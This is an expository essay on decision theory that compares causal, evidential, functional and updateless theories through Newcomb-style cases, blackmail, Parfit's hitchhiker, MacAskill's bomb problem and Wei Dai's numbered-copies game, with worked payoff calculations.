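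Yudkowsky and Soares add that an FDT agent only has to work out how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's function had a different output, which doesn't require a general theory of impossible suppositions. People seem to do this fairly well when they think about how others will anticipate them. That is some reason to expect usable rules of thumb, though people may be reasoning about character and habit, which doesn't involve supposing anything impossible.

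They also argue that CDT is no better off if the world is deterministic, since only one act is then possible for a causal agent too. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses two imaginary agents to describe the general difficulty. Alexei treats the universe as a function and looks for the input that gives him the best result. Emmy is part of her universe and takes only one action, so that action is just another fact about her surroundings. It isn't clear what it would mean for her to choose a better action than the others.

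This answers critics who say that FDT agents are deluded about what they control, because the same complaint applies to a deterministic CDT agent. It doesn't answer the logical objection. Lewis's small miracle and Dorr's different initial state both describe ways a universe could have been, but 6288 and 1048 don't add up to 3159 in any possible universe.

The FDT formula takes as given a graph of what depends on the agent's function, so it leaves open how to find those dependencies. Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operator that makes a mathematical statement true and works out what else would change, but they don't know how to define one. In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent takes one box if its graph has an arrow from its function to the prediction, and both boxes otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding the right arrows perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

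### When two systems compute the same function

An exact twin computes the same function as the agent, but a predictor's model rarely will. It may simplify the agent's reasoning or leave out most of its memories and still give the right answer about the boxes. Matching outputs don't prove dependence either. Suppose a stranger fills in a card at random with "0.5: both; 0.9: one", and an EDT agent would make the same two choices. The card contains the agent's whole input-output function, but its contents would have been the same if the agent's function had been different. If the stranger had instead copied the answers from the agent's calculations, the card would depend on the function, though no one could tell the difference by reading it.

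Neal recommends taking both boxes, on causal grounds, when the predictor sorts people by their traits. FDT gives the same advice if the forecast is based on the choices of people who decide in some other way, because a different output from the agent's function wouldn't have changed those choices. But if the predictor's category is "people who follow FDT", its members have taken one box in the past because the function returns that choice. The forecast then depends on the function even though the predictor has never modelled anybody's reasoning.

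Neal also describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes one forecast for a whole population. It uses a sample to find out which choice the majority makes, then fills the opaque box for everybody or for nobody. The objection that two-boxers end up poor fails here, because the opaque box has the same contents for everyone and those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. Neal concludes that an agent should take both.

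FDT's advice depends on how many people share the agent's function. Suppose 10% of the population do, and ignore errors in the sample:

| Everyone else | Function returns "one box" | Function returns "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| 45% take one box, 45% take both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 55% take one box, 35% take both | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

In the first population, the people who share the function decide the majority, so FDT recommends taking one box. In the second, the box is full either way, so FDT recommends taking both. CDT recommends taking both boxes in both populations.

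Yudkowsky and Soares apply similar reasoning to voting. Ten agents can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten do. FDT agents who know they all follow FDT will vote, whereas CDT agents will stay home unless they expect the other nine to vote. Neal thinks purely self-interested people should not vote in a large election, where the voters are far less alike than those ten agents.

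Most real cases lie between twins and strangers. Neal's Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as the twins' but is about two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who know little about how the other decides. Under EDT, Alice should cooperate if cooperating raises her probability that Sue cooperates by more than 0.0005 and defecting lowers it by the same amount. Neal recommends defecting. He objects that Sue's choice would be just as good a guide to what Mary, another embezzler of the same type, would do, so it isn't a prediction about Alice in particular. Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, thinks Alice and Sue may share a way of deliberating. If they do, Alice could know all her own beliefs and inclinations and still learn something about Sue from the decision she herself reaches.

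For FDT, a correlation between Alice and Sue isn't enough. Let s be Alice's probability that Sue computes the same function as she does, and suppose that Sue's choice is otherwise independent of Alice's. Then

FDT gain from cooperating = 1,000,000s − 1,000

Alice should cooperate if s is above one in a thousand. With these stakes, even a remote chance of a shared function can determine whether she should cooperate, so FDT needs a clear account of what s is the probability of.

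MacAskill objects that there may be no fact for this probability to be about, because the physical facts about a process don't settle which function it computes. For example, suppose an electronic gate's output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high. The gate computes "and" if high voltage means "true", but "or" if high voltage means "false", and nothing inside the gate makes either reading the correct one. If the same is true of brains and computers, whether Sue computes Alice's function depends on how someone chooses to interpret them.

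A defender of FDT can reply that how a predictor uses a result determines what the result means. If the predictor puts in the million whenever a lamp on her machine lights up, the lamp means "one box" even if the manual gives it another meaning. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what computations or functions are. They write in a footnote that they speak of a shared function only to simplify the exposition, and could have said that the two decision-makers depend on each other. That makes FDT less vulnerable to the gate, but not to the card. Without a shared function, the agent needs some other way to tell a card that depends on its decision from one that only happens to agree with it.

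## Cases where the causal and functional verdicts differ

In Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses without knowing whether the opaque box is full. CDT and FDT also disagree in cases where the agent already knows what the predictor did. A rescued hitchhiker knows that the driver stopped, and a blackmail victim knows that the letter has arrived. Under FDT, both should choose as if the predictor's response depended on their output, while under CDT they should take the response as given. Death in Damascus is an intermediate case, because the agent knows only that the predictor is never wrong.

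### Death in Damascus

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the story, Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for it tomorrow, and the predictions in his appointment book are perfect. The agent values survival at $1,000,000 and can either stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Agent flees | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

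Let p be the agent's probability that Death will be in Damascus. The causal sums are

Stay: 1,000,000(1 − p)

Flee: 1,000,000p − 1,000

Fleeing is better if p is above 0.5005. But, as in Gibbard and Harper's original story, becoming sure of choosing either city makes the other look better.

Joyce proposes that the agent keep revising its probabilities until the two acts look equally good, which happens when it is 50.05% confident of staying. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, work through an example with stakes a thousandth as large. An agent that starts out 90% confident of staying values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899, so it becomes more confident that it will flee and then recalculates. Causal theorists disagree about what the agent should do once the acts look equally good. Joyce permits either act, while Frank Arntzenius thinks CDT settles only what the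 agent should believe. Soares and Levinstein assume that the agent tosses a mental coin weighted to match its final probabilities. Death can foresee how the coin will land, so the agent dies anyway, and just under half the time it has also paid for the journey.

FDT recommends staying. If the agent's function had returned "flee", the appointment book would have listed Aleppo, so fleeing is worth −$1,000 and staying $0. CDT treats the agent's choice as evidence about what the book lists, but not as something the book's contents depend on.

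A causal theorist can defend the indecision as an accurate response to a horrible situation. Gibbard and Harper hold that whichever city the traveller chooses, she would have lived had she chosen the other, because her choice doesn't affect where Death is. On this view, the problem is the traveller's predicament, which CDT describes correctly.

That defence is harder to maintain if someone offers the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death cannot predict how the coin will land, so an agent that follows it has an even chance of surviving. FDT values buying the coin at $499,499, after subtracting its price and the expected cost of the journey, and so recommends buying it. A CDT agent that has settled on p = 0.5005 values staying and fleeing at $499,500 each. Tossing the coin looks no better than either and costs a dollar, so the agent declines it, even though it knows it will die without the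 coin.

Ahmed devised a similar case. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz says most causal theorists would deny that CDT gets Ahmed's case wrong. They can point out that the coin does not affect where Death goes, and that an agent should not choose an act for what it indicates. This position is consistent with taking both of Newcomb's boxes, but it means refusing to pay a dollar for an even chance of survival, which is a serious drawback. EDT also recommends buying the coin, so the case does not support FDT in particular.

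### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined an agent dying in the desert. A driver offers to take it to the city if it will withdraw $1,000 there and give her the money. She cannot enforce the agreement, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

Once the agent is in the city, CDT recommends keeping the money, since paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. EDT gives the same recommendation, because the agent already knows it is safe and paying would only be evidence that it has lost money. An agent that knows it won't pay can't honestly promise to, so the driver will probably leave it in the desert.

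An FDT agent sets its output for the input "safe in the city", which is the output the driver tried to predict. If she is equally accurate about people who would pay and people who wouldn't, the values are

Pay: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990

Don't pay: 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000

FDT therefore recommends paying, and would at any accuracy above about 0.50025. It treats the driver's decision to stop as depending on the agent's output in the city, while CDT considers only what the payment causes.

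Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for paying. First, a CDT agent in the desert would gladly bind itself to pay, and they see no reason why it should need a contract to do what it would have bound itself to do. Binding oneself also takes foresight and may be expensive. Second, they argue that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something, whereas an EDT agent might pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what a predictor had done. Third, they argue that a parent would want a beloved daughter to follow FDT, because FDT agents usually get out of the desert, and that it would be strange to hide the correct theory of rationality from one's children for their own good.

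Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if she forecasts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind when it sees both boxes full. Many people who would pay the driver would still take both boxes here. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the sight of the money or the thought of dying in the desert may sway these people, or that they may feel it is wrong to betray someone who saved their life. The two conclude that intuitions so sensitive to wording deserve little trust. If so, the same applies to the intuition in favour of paying the driver.

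A causal theorist can also explain why paying seems right without changing the theory. Most people would be ashamed to cheat the driver. If the agent would give up more than $1,000 to avoid that shame, CDT recommends paying, and the driver can see that the promise is honest. FDT and CDT disagree only about an agent with no such feelings, and it is much less obvious that such an agent has a reason to pay after reaching safety.

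### Blackmail by a predictor

An agent might pay the driver to avoid shame, but most people feel no obligation to a blackmailer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She can perfectly predict whether the agent would pay, and she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent would.

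An agent that has received the letter loses $1,000 if it pays and $1,000,000 if it refuses, so CDT and EDT both recommend paying. An FDT agent supposes that its function returns "refuse" whenever such a letter arrives. The blackmailer would have predicted this and not started the program, so refusing is worth $0 and paying is worth −$1,000. The agent's output affects whether the program runs, but CDT leaves out this effect because the program is already running when the agent decides.

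FDT's recommendation also depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. Let e be the probability that she wrongly expects payment from someone who would refuse:

Pay: −1,000

Refuse: −1,000,000e

At an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 payment. An FDT agent therefore refuses even when it holds a letter that it knows was sent by mistake, and loses $1,000,000. Above 0.1%, FDT recommends paying. Yudkowsky and Soares say the agent pays at 0.011%, apparently a slip for 0.11%, since refusing would cost only $110 on average at 0.011%.

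Schwarz lowers the blackmailer's demand to a single payment of $1 to make the causal case as strong as he can. If the agent doesn't pay, an indiscretion will ruin it. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the agent is certain that it will never face anything like this again, so refusing can't deter anyone. An agent that refuses usually avoids being blackmailed, but Schwarz writes that for this agent "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," and he thinks it would be insane not to pay.

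Lowering the price also means that the predictor must be much more accurate before FDT recommends refusing. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. Such an agent would then be very surprised to see the letter. A reader of Schwarz's post relays an argument from another forum that a victim who is going to refuse should suspect they are only a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's calculations. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He admits that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

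Schwarz also objects to how Yudkowsky and Soares describe the choice. An agent can refuse only if it has received a letter, but FDT evaluates refusing mainly by situations in which no letter comes and there is nothing to refuse. He recommends that they discuss only what would happen if FDT returned "refuse" for that input, not what would happen if the agent refused. This correction is fair, and it clarifies the disagreement. Under CDT, the agent compares two ways of dealing with a letter, whereas under FDT it compares a world that probably contains a letter with one that probably doesn't.

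### A letter that only brings news

In XOR blackmail, CDT and FDT both recommend refusing to pay, while EDT recommends paying. The name comes from "exclusive or", the logical term for "one or the other but not both". The case is a useful control because CDT's agreement with FDT suggests that FDT and EDT don't differ on blackmail simply because their developers had different attitudes to threats.

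The agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and how the agent would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. She sends the letter only if exactly one of these holds:

- There are no termites, and the agent will pay.
- There are termites, and the agent will not pay.

The agent receives the letter, which explains all this. An EDT agent reasons that there are no termites if it pays and that there are if it refuses, so it compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pays.

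Soares and Levinstein reply that paying does nothing about termites. Suppose that termites infest 1% of houses, and compare 1,000 owners who would pay with 1,000 who would refuse:

| | Would pay | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with termites | 10 | 10 |
| Letters sent | 990 | 10 |
| Total payments | $990,000 | $0 |

The owners who would pay have just as many termites as those who wouldn't, and they lose $990,000 to the predictor. A letter is good news for them only because the predictor doesn't write to the ones who have termites.

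CDT recommends refusing because the agent would be $1,000 poorer after paying, with or without termites. FDT gives the same advice for a different reason. Let t be the probability of termites before any letter arrives:

Return "pay": −1,000,000t − 1,000(1 − t)

Return "refuse": −1,000,000t

Refusing is better by 1,000(1 − t). FDT counts the effect of the agent's output on the letter, but the letter itself does no harm. By contrast, in the earlier blackmail case, the same kind of prediction determined whether a program that could do $1,000,000 of damage would run.

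The CDT and FDT agents also disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose an agent has termites and refuses to pay. According to CDT, the letter would still have come if the agent had paid. That would make the predictor's statement false, although she never errs in Yudkowsky and Soares's version. According to FDT, no letter would have come. Yudkowsky and Soares take the CDT answer as a sign of what goes wrong with CDT in other cases, but it does no harm here because both agents refuse.

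### The bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives a case in which the causal verdict seems much harder to reject. An agent faces two open boxes and must take one. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted the agent would take Right. She left a note saying she had predicted Right. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another predictor.

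CDT and EDT recommend paying $100 to take Right. MacAskill thinks FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's function returned "Left", the simulation would have taken Left too, and there would be no bomb. If burning to death is as bad as losing D dollars, the functional sums are

Left: −D/10^24

Right: −100

FDT recommends Left unless D is more than 10^26, because it counts the predictor's decision about where to put the bomb as an effect of the output. CDT doesn't, since the bomb is in front of the agent and taking Left will set it off.

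MacAskill defends the causal verdict with a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of the state of the world and the result of each act should choose the act with the best result. The agent should not need a theory of expected value, because it has no uncertainty to average over. He considers the recommendation to take Left worse than any that critics have held against CDT or EDT. A supporter of FDT can answer that paying Parfit's driver violates the same principle, but this may persuade some people to refuse to pay the driver rather than to take Left and burn.

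The best defence of taking Left is based on the results for everyone who might face the boxes. Among a trillion trillion agents that would take Left on seeing a bomb, about one would find a bomb, and the rest would save $100. Abram Demski, who works on UDT, generalizes this argument in a comment on MacAskill's essay. The description of the case includes the predictor's method and failure rate, so it allows for other outcomes. Demski holds that one should judge an agent by how well it does across all those possibilities, weighted by the probabilities in the description.

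FDT's advice depends on what the simulation saw, which MacAskill's wording leaves open. As another commenter points out, if the simulation saw an empty left-hand box, the sensible policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb. The predictor would then almost always leave Left empty. An agent that saw a bomb could conclude that the predictor had made a mistake and take Right, as UDT recommends. The forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* removes the ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb.

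### If the agent may be the simulation

Suppose the predictor showed the simulation the bomb and the note, and the simulation was conscious. An agent that sees a bomb then can't be sure it is the real participant. If it is the simulation, the predictor hasn't yet decided where to put anything, and the note is false. Neither MacAskill nor his commenters do the causal calculation, so the derivation below is original.

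Assume that both instances of the agent care only about what happens to the real one, and that either would take Left if it were empty. The agent gives equal weight to each instance that sees a bomb, and the predictor's errors matter only where stated. The real participant's losses are then:

| | Agent takes Left | Agent takes Right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is real | D | $100 |
| Agent is simulated; real participant would take Right on seeing a bomb | $0 | $100 |
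| Agent is simulated; real participant would take Left on seeing a bomb | $0 | D |

If the agent expects the other instance to take Right, both instances will see a bomb, and each is equally likely to be the one choosing. So

CDT gain from Left = 1/2 × 100 − 1/2 × (D − 100) = 100 − D/2

This is negative if D is more than $200, so the agent should take Right. Its copy reasons the same way and will also take Right, as the agent expects.

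If the agent expects the other instance to take Left, it should also expect a real participant to see a bomb only if the predictor has erred. The agent's probability of being real is therefore about 10^−24. If the agent is simulated and takes Right, the predictor will put a bomb in Left, and the real participant will take Left and burn. Taking Left therefore gains almost all of D, so the agent should take Left. Its copy reasons the same way and also takes Left, which again confirms the agent's expectation.

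For expectations in between, let x be the agent's probability that the other instance would take Left on seeing a bomb. Ignoring the predictor's errors,

CDT gain from Left = [(2x − 1)D + 200(1 − x)] / (2 − x)

With D at $1,000,000, this is positive if x is above 0.49995. A CDT agent takes Left if it thinks its copy has at least about a 50% chance of taking Left, and otherwise takes Right.

Both answers are self-consistent, so the possibility of being simulated is not enough to make CDT agree with FDT. The real participant almost certainly loses nothing if both instances take Left, and loses $100 if both take Right. FDT chooses Left because it sets both outputs at once. CDT permits Left, as Cooper and colleagues' theorem would lead one to expect, but it also permits Right, because an agent that expects its copy to avoid the bomb will avoid it too.

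The commenter who asked what the simulation saw pointed out that a selfish agent has no such choice. As in Newcomb's problem, it cares only about the case in which it is real, so it should take Right whatever it expects its copy to do. Another reader replied that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening their eyes. The first commenter agreed, but said that someone who had not committed could still rationally take Right, and the reader accepted this.

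If MacAskill's agent is certain that it is real, as his principle requires, CDT recommends Right. But it is doubtful that any evidence could justify that certainty if a conscious simulation saw the same bomb and note. CDT also recommends Right if the predictor made the forecast without a conscious simulation.

### Judging an act and judging an agent

MacAskill thinks much of the disagreement disappears once people say what they are judging. In chess, the player who gives checkmate wins, but someone who thinks only about checkmate will play badly. Players do better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, a standard for right acts need not be a good method for making decisions.

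MacAskill proposes applying the causal standard separately to everything, including acts and dispositions, which he calls "global" CDT. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though the right kind of person to be is one who cooperates, since others can often tell what someone is like and treat them accordingly. He says much the same about blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker. In the hitchhiker case, the rescued agent should keep its $1,000, though it was right to be the kind of agent that would hand it over. MacAskill sees no contradiction, because the act and the disposition are different things.

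On this view, CDT and FDT are not really rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares compare how well agents do if they follow each theory, which tests methods rather than acts. MacAskill adds that the best method depends on what the world is like. If people burned FDT's followers at the stake, he would want his daughter to follow something else. He also thinks no human brain could constantly do the calculations any of these theories require, so a good method for people would consist mostly of simpler rules.

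Schwarz makes a similar point about Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT agents do better. If two agents both hold a blackmail letter, the CDT agent loses less. If both see $1 million in a transparent box, the CDT agent leaves with $1,000 more. FDT looks better only if one counts how rarely its followers receive such letters and how often they see the million in the box. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should count this, but thinks a better test of a decision theory is how it does across many decision problems, however those problems arose.

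He also argues that FDT does not even reliably pick the method an engineer would choose. In his example, someone is deciding whether to have children. Doing so would make their life miserable, but they believe that their father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, they might not exist, and they would much rather exist miserably than not at all. Let E be the value of a childless life, M the cost of having children, and s the probability that their father would have had none if FDT had recommended it. Then

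Have children: E − M

Have none: (1 − s)E

FDT recommends having children if sE is greater than M. A CDT agent with the same father has no children and is happier.

A reader objected that the example leads to an infinite regress if every ancestor faced the same choice and always followed FDT. Schwarz replied that he meant a case where the father only probably made the same choice. His example is stronger than the blackmail case in one respect. A blackmailer responds to what the agent would do, so an engineer can protect the agent by making it refuse. The father's choice did not depend on anything about his child, so no engineer could help the child by making it follow FDT. The father's choice still matters under FDT because he may have run the same function as the child.

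Schwarz prefers to change what agents want. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than give in, so it refuses to pay and blackmailers leave it alone. One that cares about its twin as much as itself cooperates in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither change makes a CDT agent take only one box in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems practically never arise. He grants that purely selfish agents might do better over their lives by following FDT. But his solution gives up FDT's promise that an agent can refuse to pay blackmailers while caring only about its money.

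### The argument against separating the two judgments

Defenders of UDT object that an act can't be assessed apart from how the agent came to face the choice. In his comment on MacAskill's essay, Demski says that a proper decision problem must include a "construction", a procedure for putting agents into the situation it describes. In MacAskill's bomb problem, the construction is a predictor that simulates agents and places the bomb accordingly, so one can work out how well followers of any decision theory do on average. An agent that takes Left almost never sees a bomb, and Demski counts this in the agent's favour.

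MacAskill replies that judging choices by earlier probabilities leads to absurd results. Suppose he used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and found he prefers hummus. By his earlier probabilities, avocado would be the better choice. Demski answers that an agent can adopt the policy "choose whichever I turn out to prefer", which does best even by the earlier probabilities. Demski's answer works because the agent's choice of sandwich has no effect on what it tasted or learned beforehand. In the bomb case, by contrast, the agent's policy for what to do after seeing a bomb affects how likely it is to see one.

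A fuller version of the argument distinguishes a decision problem from a single moment of choice, in which an agent has certain beliefs and a set of possible acts. Global CDT judges the act by those beliefs alone, but a description of the moment doesn't show whether an agent that follows a given theory could ever hold those beliefs and be right. In the smoking lesion, for example, people who follow CDT all smoke, so among them smoking can't be a sign of the lesion. A CDT agent that believes it is a sign has been given false statistics about agents like itself. The transparent-boxes case doesn't have this defect. The predictor can work out what any agent would do on seeing a full box, and then fill the box or leave it empty, so the average winnings of each policy are well defined.

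The same defenders argue that an agent is more than a series of separate moments. Just as a shark's skin and heart both serve the whole animal, an agent's decisions should serve a common purpose. Under global CDT, the hitchhiker in the desert should become someone who will pay, but once in the city, it is wrong to pay. If the hitchhiker has the same goals in both places, to live and to keep as much money as possible, a good theory's recommendations shouldn't conflict.

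This argument counts against the view that the two judgments answer different questions and never compete, because the hitchhiker in the city can't both pay and keep the money. But it does not show that the causal theorist must change the judgment about the act. A rescued agent may care only about what happens from now on in the world where the driver stopped, and no longer care about people the driver left behind. The hitchhikers in the desert and the city then have different aims, so different acts serve them. Even the fuller version of the argument allows for agents whose aims depend in this way on which world turns out to be real.

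Applying UDT also requires deciding which probabilities count as the earlier ones. A textbook case supplies them, but a person looking at a bomb has to decide how far back to go and which facts to treat as still open. CDT doesn't require this decision, since it evaluates an act by what the agent believes when it chooses. This makes CDT easier to apply, but the driver still leaves the CDT agent in the desert.

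The causal and functional verdicts are based on different kinds of dependence. FDT's advice assumes that the predictor models what the agent would do on the input it actually receives.

| Case | CDT | FDT | Dependence CDT counts | Dependence FDT counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in Damascus | No stable choice; won't buy the random coin | Stay; buy the coin if offered | The journey doesn't change where Death will be | The appointment depends on the output |
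| Parfit's hitchhiker | Keep the money | Pay | Paying doesn't bring about the earlier rescue | The driver's decision depends on the output in the city |
| Predictive blackmail | Pay | Refuse if the error rate is below 0.1% | Paying stops the program | Whether the program starts depends on the output |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse (EDT pays) | Refuse | Paying doesn't affect the termites | The letter depends on the output, but the termites don't |
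| Bomb, agent certainly real | Right | Left | Taking Left sets off the bomb | The bomb's location depends on the output |
| Bomb, agent possibly simulated and not selfish | Left or Right, depending on what it expects of its copy | Left | A simulated choice causes the bomb's placement; a real one sets it off or avoids it | Both instances' choices depend on the output |

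## Copies of one agent that receive different inputs

If a predictor considers only what an agent would do on one input, the agent can choose the best output for that input and ignore the rest of its input-output function. This doesn't work if the payoff depends on the combination of outputs that the same procedure returns for two inputs. Wei Dai found a simple case of this kind after proposing UDT, and it led him to revise the theory.

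### Two numbered copies

The case comes from Wei Dai's post *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, which *Functional Side Effects* quotes. Omega tells an agent that it has just been copied and that each copy has a number, either 1 or 2. This agent's number is 1. Each copy must pick A or B without communicating with the other. Each receives $10 if their picks differ and nothing if they match.

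Most people quickly see that copy 1 could take A and copy 2 could take B. The original version of UDT, now usually called UDT 1.0, has trouble finding this solution. The agent takes its input as given and evaluates each possible output for that input. To evaluate A, copy 1 therefore needs to know how likely copy 2 is to return B if copy 1 returns A. Garrabrant explains that the copies will probably choose alike, because every reason for the procedure to return A on input 1 is also a reason for it to return A on input 2.

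The agent fails even if it is unsure whether the other copy will return the same letter. Let m be the probability it assigns to a match, whichever letter it is considering. Each letter then has an expected value of 10(1 − m), so the two tie at every value of m. Suppose the agent breaks ties alphabetically. Copy 2 does the same calculation and breaks the tie the same way, so both copies return A and get nothing.

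They would do better to toss coins. Two independent tosses differ half the time, so each copy gets $5 on average. The tosses must be independent, though. Many programs get their "random" numbers from a formula, and copying such a program also copies the formula's current state, so both copies would draw the same letter.

UDT 1.0 doesn't make failure inevitable, because McAllister's version doesn't specify where the probabilities come from. A programmer could make copy 1 certain that copy 2 will return B, and copy 2 certain that copy 1 will return A. Copy 1 would then choose A, copy 2 would choose B, and both beliefs would be true. But the opposite pair of beliefs would work just as well, and nothing in the problem favours either pair, so a programmer who picks one has solved the problem for the agent.

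One could try to derive such beliefs from the general requirements that they be certain, true, and right about what would happen if someone altered one copy's output and left the other's alone. Only the two successful pairs of beliefs meet all three requirements. But the last requirement holds the other copy's output fixed, as CDT does. It would therefore make both players defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma between numbered twins who each want only their own money.

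### Choosing the whole function

Wei Dai's revision, UDT 1.1, has the agent choose an entire input-output function before it uses its number. With two inputs and two outputs, there are four functions to compare:

| Function | Copy 1 returns | Copy 2 returns | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | $0 |
| A on 1, B on 2 | A | B | $10 |
| B on 1, A on 2 | B | A | $10 |
| Always B | B | B | $0 |

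McAllister writes the value of a function f as

Value of f = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where M(f, E) is the probability of the execution histories E if the procedure implements f. The agent's own number appears nowhere in the formula, so both copies do exactly the same calculation. Once the agent has found the best function, it looks up the output for its own number. The similarity between the copies, which made UDT 1.0 fail, now ensures that they pick the same function.

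Two functions are equally good, so the agent still needs a tie-break. It can list each function's outputs in order and choose the function whose list comes first alphabetically, which is "A on 1, B on 2". If each copy instead tossed a coin to choose between the two good functions, they would again return different letters only half the time. The shared rule is therefore worth $5 to each copy. Copies share the rule because they run the same program, whereas two strangers would need a convention that both already knew.

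FDT's formula also sets the output for a single input, so an FDT agent that follows it literally has the same problem as a UDT 1.0 agent.

### Garrabrant's diagnosis

Garrabrant thinks UDT 1.1 is the wrong correction and says he prefers UDT 1.0. In his view, copy 1 went wrong because it considered only its outputs and ignored the side effects of how it reaches them. He thinks it should try to return one letter in a way that has the side effect of copy 2 returning the other.

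For example, copy 1 can return A by following either the rule "always return A" or the rule "return A for 1 and B for 2". If copy 2 settles on the same rule, it will return A under the first rule and B under the second. Garrabrant suggests that the agent search through functions, considering both what each would return on input 1 and what side effects it would have. The search might lead the agent to run the UDT 1.1 calculation, and both copies would then get their $10. A commenter thought this suggestion closely resembled UDT2, a proposal in which an agent chooses what program to turn into.

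Copy 2's choice follows from the agent's whole input-output function, so it is a side effect only in the weaker of Garrabrant's two senses. The numbered copies are therefore a problem for theories that evaluate outputs one at a time, but not for every input-output account.

It may seem odd to reject UDT 1.1 and then recommend running it. Garrabrant's complaint is about what copy 1 assumes. Let k be the probability that copy 2 will return the letter that copy 1's chosen function gives for input 2. Then

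A on 1, B on 2: 10k

Always A: 10(1 − k)

Garrabrant reads UDT 1.1 as setting k to 1, as if copy 1 had complete control over copy 2. He would rather have the agent work out how copy 2 will respond. The choice between these approaches makes little difference in the $10 game, where "A on 1, B on 2" is better than "always A" at any k above 1/2. Garrabrant grants that complete control seems a fair assumption there, but he doesn't want to build it into the theory, because the copies might have different preferences in another problem.

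### Copies that want different things

In the comments, he gives an example in which copy 1 dies if the letters match and copy 2 dies if they differ.

| | Copy 2 returns A | Copy 2 returns B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 returns A | Copy 1 dies | Copy 2 dies |
| Copy 1 returns B | Copy 2 dies | Copy 1 dies |

Suppose each copy knows its number, cares only about its own survival, and runs the UDT 1.1 calculation with its own preferences. Copy 1 wants the letters to differ, so it picks "A on 1, B on 2". Copy 2 wants them to match, so it picks "always A". Both copies return A, so copy 1 dies. Each copy assumed that the other would follow the function it had picked itself, but they wanted opposite outcomes, so one of them had to be wrong.

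Garrabrant says he would choose at random, so that his other copy couldn't take advantage of him. Let p be the probability that copy 1 returns A, and q the probability that copy 2 does. Then

Copy 1's chance of survival = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

If p is 0.9 and copy 2 knows it, copy 2 will return A and leave copy 1 with a 10% chance. If p is 0.5, copy 1's chance is 50% whatever copy 2 does.

The example is a good reason not to assume that an agent controls a copy with opposed aims. It is less clearly a counterexample to UDT 1.1, at least as McAllister defines it, because his definition has a single utility function that depends on the execution histories and not on the input the agent receives. Two copies that each want only their own survival do not share such a function.

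Garrabrant's example is also extreme, since whatever saves one copy kills the other. Suppose instead that each copy gets $5 if it returns A and the other returns B, $4 if it returns B and the other returns A, and nothing if the letters match. Each copy would prefer to be the one that returns A. If they choose independently and both return A with probability 5/9, neither can do better by changing its odds, and each expects 20/9 dollars, or about $2.22. If both follow "A on 1, B on 2", copy 1 gets $5 and copy 2 gets $4, so even copy 2 does much better than when they choose independently.

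Copy 2 has a reason to follow that function even if it doesn't control copy 1. If it expects copy 1 to return A, it gets $4 by returning B and nothing by returning A. Control is also unnecessary whenever the copies want exactly the same thing. If a function is the best one for both, changing one copy's output produces another function, which can't be better, so a copy that expects the other to follow the best function can't do better than to follow it too. A shared program and a shared tie-break give it a reason to expect that. In the game where one copy must die, no function gives both copies a reason to follow it unless they randomise.

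### Choosing before looking at the number

One commenter rejected Garrabrant's premise that copy 1 has already seen its number when it chooses, because the agent can store the number unread in an external memory, choose a function, and only then look. Both copies will choose the same function, because neither has yet used anything that distinguishes it from the other. The agent already counts what the other copy does among the consequences when it chooses the function. The commenter thought it was a matter of language whether we say that one copy controls the other's choice or that the other's choice is a side effect.

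Garrabrant replied that seeing the number might change what the agent wants. An agent that has already looked cannot just forget the number, and should not, unless an earlier self has bound it to do so. According to the commenter, this gives the agent even more reason to choose first, because a later self with different preferences might work against its present ones. The agent should therefore make important decisions while it still has the preferences it endorses. No one has to force the later self to comply, because the agent's program chooses first and looks afterwards.

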